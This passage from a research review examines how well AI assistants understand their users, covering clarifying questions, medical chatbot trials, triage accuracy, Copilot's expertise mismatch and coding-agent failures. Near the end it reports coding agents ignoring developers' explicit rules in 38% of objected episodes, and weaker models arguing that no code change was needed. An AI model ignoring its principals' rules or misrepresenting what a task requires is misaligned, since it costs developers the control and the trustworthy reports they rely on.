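| Are you deciding whether to see a doctor? | 90% | 20% | 0.39 bits | 86% |
| Are you worried about the mole? | 80% | 90% | 0.01 bits | 60% |

She will say yes to the first question with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If she says yes, the chance that she is deciding rises to 0.54/0.62, or 87%, and the entropy falls to 0.55 bits. If she says no, that chance falls to 16%, and the entropy is 0.63 bits. The average entropy, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.58 bits, 0.39 less than before the question.

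Asking a question is useful only if the answer could change the chatbot's reply. Either answer to the second question would leave deciding as her more likely aim, so the reply would be the same. The first question would also waste her time if the chatbot were already 95% sure that she was deciding, because a no would only lower that to 70%. The chatbot also needn't ask if one reply serves both aims, such as telling her that the mole can safely wait until morning but that she should book an appointment this week.

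To calculate any of this, the chatbot needs an estimate of how people with each aim tend to answer. As in an assistance game, it needs a fairly good model of users in general before it can learn efficiently about any one user.

An assistant can learn a lot about a user from a few answers. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, the accuracy of the interview twins fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. If the assistant asked, a user might also say something like the single sentence that helped GPT-6 Astra so much in HorizonBench.

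However, models haven't always been good at asking clarifying questions. MediQ, a 2024 study of simulated medical consultations, found that telling models to ask questions made their answers less accurate, while having them ask only when unsure helped. Ambig-SWE, a study of programming tasks, found that models were poor at recognizing incomplete requests but did considerably better on them when they interacted with the user. Both studies used simulated users and models weaker than today's best.

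Developers can train assistants to ask clarifying questions. Laidlaw and colleagues objected that rewarding each reply on its own discourages questions, and Suh and colleagues cite work that instead simulates the rest of the conversation to see whether a question helps. This works only if the simulated user leaves out details as real users do, because an assistant has nothing to ask a user who gives every detail in the first message.

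Incomplete requests are harder to fulfil. When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user on 65 maths and programming tasks, the assistant's average score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score a more realistic estimate of how the assistant would do with people. But UserLM-8b mentioned only about three quarters of the information in its instructions, and it often added demands that weren't in them. Even a highly capable assistant can't work out by reasoning alone which function name a user has in mind, but it can ask the user.

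## Trials and conversation records with real users

Trials with real users measure outcomes, such as whether people make better decisions after talking to a chatbot. These outcomes don't directly show how well the system understood its users, because it can guess wrong without doing harm, or guess right and fail to act on it. Researchers seldom ask the system what it expected of its users, so they have to judge from the conversations which failures came from a poor user model.

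### A medical trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help the public decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and a participant's list counted as correct if it included any of them.

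Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they normally used at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The models also answered the same questions on their own, after reading the full scenario.

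| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

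People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have. Even so, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

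The first three rows show where information got lost. On their own, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on average, but they did so in only about 69% of conversations with users. Part of that 26-point drop must have come from what users left out, though some users also asked narrower questions than the researchers did. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions users then listed, 39% were relevant, so users did hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

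A model's performance alone poorly predicted its performance with people. Command R+ was the weakest of the three models at naming conditions alone, but it named a relevant one in more conversations than the other two, although the margins of error overlap. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Tests with simulated patients didn't predict the results with real participants either.

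### Which failures involve the user model

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or on their own, and the other nine never did. One person whose scenario described gallstones told Command R+ about the pain but didn't say where it was, how bad it was or how often it came.

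The user left these details out, but a good user model would have predicted that. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), a comment from the American Academy of Family Physicians, likewise concludes that chatbots must get better at asking for information that patients don't realize is relevant.

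*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the models in the trial knew enough to ask but "did not have the objective to ask". On this account, pretraining gives a model no reason to notice what is missing from a text, which would make the failure to ask a case of *disuse*. The trial can't confirm this because nobody asked the models which symptoms people with gallstones tend to leave out.

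In two conversations, the model wrote mainly about a minor term in the user's message ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other). The scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details, and these models failed to identify which part of the message the user needed help with. Another model gave a participant in Britain part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number, so at best it had no consistent estimate of where the user was.

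Other failures were mainly errors of medical judgment. Two people told GPT-4o that they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to seek emergency care, which was correct, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had said that the headache came on suddenly, so asking the second person about this might have led to the right advice. But the three symptoms they both reported can also mean meningitis, so GPT-4o should have sent both people to hospital without needing to ask.

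Poor medical judgment by the models also caused much of the trouble with urgency. When given all the facts and tested without users, the models chose the right level of care only 56% of the time, so people who followed their advice would often have chosen wrongly even with perfect communication.

Users' behavior also contributed, though responsibility for it is harder to assign. Some asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed the reply. One seems to have deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions. Two appeared to trust the model because it sounded human or confident. A system could anticipate some of this, for example by clearly presenting one recommendation instead of listing possibilities that users can't choose between.

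The participants were also acting out a written scenario and had to pick out its important facts, whereas someone who is really ill feels the pain and can answer questions about it. But a frightened patient may describe symptoms less clearly than a calm participant who can copy from a text.

### Getting the system to ask

The trial used models from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it with members of the public and the strongest models of 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but didn't know whether users would benefit. Two larger or more recent trials tested somewhat newer models, and each compared different instructions given to the same model.

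In Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, the participants had real symptoms.

Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two asked standard questions from medical training, and two chose their own questions.

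Some participants later reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and physicians compared the chatbot's lists with 517 of these diagnoses. The versions that interviewed the user were about 28% more accurate on average, counting a list as accurate if its five diagnoses included the right one. The same underlying model did much better when its instructions made it ask questions, which is good evidence that it had an ability it wasn't using.

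It didn't need a detailed model of each user to do this, because a list of questions that suits patients in general was enough. The versions that asked standard questions were right 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, Breda and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the diagnoses. They didn't measure what users understood or did next, and in the British trial at least as much was lost at that later stage.

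*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring what patients get out of a conversation. The study included 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some used Gemini 2.5 Flash with minimal instructions. For others, the same model followed a set procedure in which it asked about the visit and the patient's history, explained what to expect, answered questions and suggested topics to raise.

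| | Minimal instructions | Set procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rated the preparation comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians rated it well matched to the patient's health context | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Patients felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Patients were satisfied | 62.0% | 74.0% |

Clinicians and patients both preferred the set procedure, but their ratings of individual conversations weren't significantly correlated. Tan and colleagues tested whether the correlation was stronger than 0.30, so a weaker correlation is possible. A developer who has only clinicians' ratings can't assume that patients found the same conversations useful. Patients' ratings are also imperfect, because a patient can feel well prepared after misunderstanding what she read, and patients completed the survey for only about half of the conversations.

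Newer models don't seem reliably better at judging how urgent a health problem is, and asking more questions won't help if the system misjudges that. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement with newer models. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o chose the right urgency in 42.0% of 112 cases, GPT-5 in 45.5% and GPT-5.4 in 42.9%. All three recognized every emergency but tended to rate milder cases as more urgent than they were.

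*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found the opposite error in ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such results depend partly on how researchers ask the question. None of these tests involved real patients, so they measure medical judgement and can't show how well the models deal with users.

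### Who Copilot's replies seem to be written for

A system can also misjudge how much its users know. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, looked for this in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. They had GPT-4-Turbo give each conversation three labels on a scale from novice to expert:

- the user's expertise, judged from the user's messages alone
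- the expertise shown in Copilot's replies, judged from the replies alone
- the expertise that the replies seemed to assume in the user, also judged from the replies alone

| Expertise | Novice | Beginner | Intermediate | Proficient | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own | 63.9% | 12.6% | 16.7% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Assumed by the replies | 25.7% | 14.7% | 37.2% | 21.3% | 1.1% |
| Shown in the replies | 17.3% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 34.9% | 42.4% |

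The user had less expertise than Copilot in 80.1% of conversations. Copilot's replies suited someone with more expertise than the user in 57.4% and someone with less in 4.23%. This looks like the curse of knowledge and resembles the way doctors overestimate their patients' reading levels.

With the five labels scored from 1 to 5, users average 1.7, the assumed readers of the replies average 2.6, and the replies average 3.8. This gives a rough value of 0.42 for the index w, meaning that the assumed reader is about 42% of the way from the real user to Copilot. That is slightly below the values for GPT-4.1's predictions about chemistry students.

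But the labels could exaggerate the error. GPT-4-Turbo used the same replies to judge both Copilot's expertise and the reader Copilot assumed, so it may have inferred an expert reader merely because a reply sounded expert. People also reveal little in a short request, so a lawyer who types "make this clause shorter" may look like a novice. Nearly two thirds of users were labeled novices, the lowest level, so the replies could only match their level or overestimate it. Among the other users, about 12% got replies that assumed too little expertise.

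Three of the researchers checked the labels by reading 50 conversations each. They used three levels of expertise because they found five very hard to tell apart, and they agreed with a three-level version of the classifier at least 70% of the time. This only weakly supports the labels on users, because about three quarters of users were novices or beginners, and someone who called everybody a beginner might have agreed about as often. The check also seems to have covered only the expertise of users and of Copilot, not the assumed expertise on which the 57.4% depends.

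Overestimating users didn't seem to displease them. Palta and colleagues used a model to estimate users' satisfaction from the conversations, and satisfaction was generally higher when the replies were expert, whatever the user's level. It was lower when the user knew more than the replies showed. The correlation between satisfaction and how far the user's expertise exceeded that of the replies was −0.29 in complex tasks and close to zero in simple ones. However, users at each level wrote more when the replies were at a similar level to their own.

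More than half of the conversations were about creative writing or programming, where a novice may want expert work without needing to understand how Copilot did it. But someone who asks about a mole on their skin has to understand the reply to act on it, and estimated satisfaction doesn't measure understanding. These results are also all correlations. To find out whether overestimating users' expertise harms them, researchers would have to randomly vary the level of the replies and then test what users understood.

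### Explaining expertise to beginners

Models may sometimes explain things to beginners better than human experts. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who had never tutored maths. Each wrote replies to five mistakes that real schoolchildren had made, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 times 9 plus 2.

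Some of these novice tutors first read a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert teachers. Others read a guide that GPT-4o wrote from 320 exchanges, each containing a novice's and an expert's reply to the same mistake. Other groups got a guide that GPT-4o wrote without any exchanges, a three-step version of the exchange-based guide, or no guide. Each group had 85 to 99 people.

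GPT-4o then scored every reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was. The table shows how far the novices scored below expert teachers who had answered the same mistakes.

| Guide | Points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, without exchanges | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, with exchanges, in three steps | 0.46 |
| Experts' own account | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, with exchanges, in any format | −0.09 |

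The novices who read GPT-4o's unrestricted guide did about as well as the experts and half a point better than those who read the experts' own account. This fits laboratory experiments suggesting that experts may no longer notice what a beginner needs to hear. GPT-4o could compare what experts did with what novices did, and didn't have to rely on the experts' explanations.

The advantage is narrower than the paper's title implies. Replies based on the two guides didn't differ significantly in usefulness, and about four fifths of the improvement was in how caring they were. In its guide, GPT-4o told tutors to acknowledge the child's effort first and end with encouragement, whereas the experts listed encouragement among many options. The advantage also disappeared when GPT-4o had to use three steps, so the format mattered. Cho and colleagues had experienced tutors rate a sample of replies to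 check the scoring, but no child read the replies, and nobody measured whether the replies helped anyone learn.

Current models can also adjust an explanation when they know who will read it. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) had models rewrite answers to 459 research questions for different audiences. When the audience changed from college level to a more senior one, GPT-5.1 used more jargon in 93% of cases, the smaller GPT-5 mini in 86%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all of them. These results show that the models adjusted their answers in the right direction, but not whether they adjusted them by the right amount for a real reader.

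### Whether newer models misjudge users more often

Nobody seems to have measured whether the strongest models of 2026 misread ordinary people's requests, or write above their heads, more or less often than earlier models did. A proper test would give the same requests to successive models, then ask the users what they had meant and check what they understood. The closest evidence on writing comes from readability formulas, such as the Flesch–Kincaid grade level:

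grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude answered medical questions in significantly more complex prose than physicians did, while the older models Mixtral and MedPaLM wrote at about the physicians' level. Asking for a simpler version made the answers easier to read, as measured by a readability formula. But the formula doesn't account for meaning. "It is benign" scores 1.3, about right for a six-year-old, yet a patient may still misunderstand it.

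*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models with more correct answers also tended to write longer ones (a correlation of 0.78). The models wrote longer answers than human experts did, especially to easy questions, though their prose was only slightly denser. The scoring method gives credit for each correct point, so it favours long answers. If developers train models on similar scores, they may reward detail that a lay user doesn't need.

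Only one of these studies, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), asked laypeople how well they understood the answers. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers to patients' questions. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were harder for the laypeople to understand. With so few raters, this only hints that medically better answers can be harder to understand unless developers check both accuracy and clarity.

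Most evidence on misread requests comes from programming. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, which can edit files and run commands. Using GPT-5.4, they identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done.

In 27% of these episodes, the agent misread what the developer wanted. It usually chose a plausible interpretation of a vague request, such as adding endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left something important out of the request. A larger share of all episodes (38%) involved breaking an explicit rule. When an agent had read the rule and ignored it, the problem was not a poor model of what the developer wanted.

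Episodes became less common between September 2024 and April 2026, whereas one would expect an increase if agents were getting worse at understanding what users want. But Tang and colleagues couldn't compare models, because one of their two collections doesn't record which model the developer used and nearly all the recorded replies in the other come from Claude models. Developers may also have learned to write clearer requests. The count includes only typed objections, so it misses developers who fixed the code themselves or gave up without objecting.

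Some users say assistants still don't ask enough questions. *Feedback by Design* (2026) interviewed 16 people about conversations that had gone wrong. Ten said the assistant lost track of the original goal, and one complained that the coding tool Cursor "just takes your command as law" without asking for clarification.

The strongest models may be better at working out what users want. *SWE-Journey* (2026) tested coding assistants on long tasks with different user personas, some of which made vague requests. Stronger models generally did better. Claude Opus 5 and HY4-Preview often asked questions, which helped them identify the real task and write code that passed more tests. Weaker models often looked in the wrong part of the code and then tended to argue that no change was necessary.
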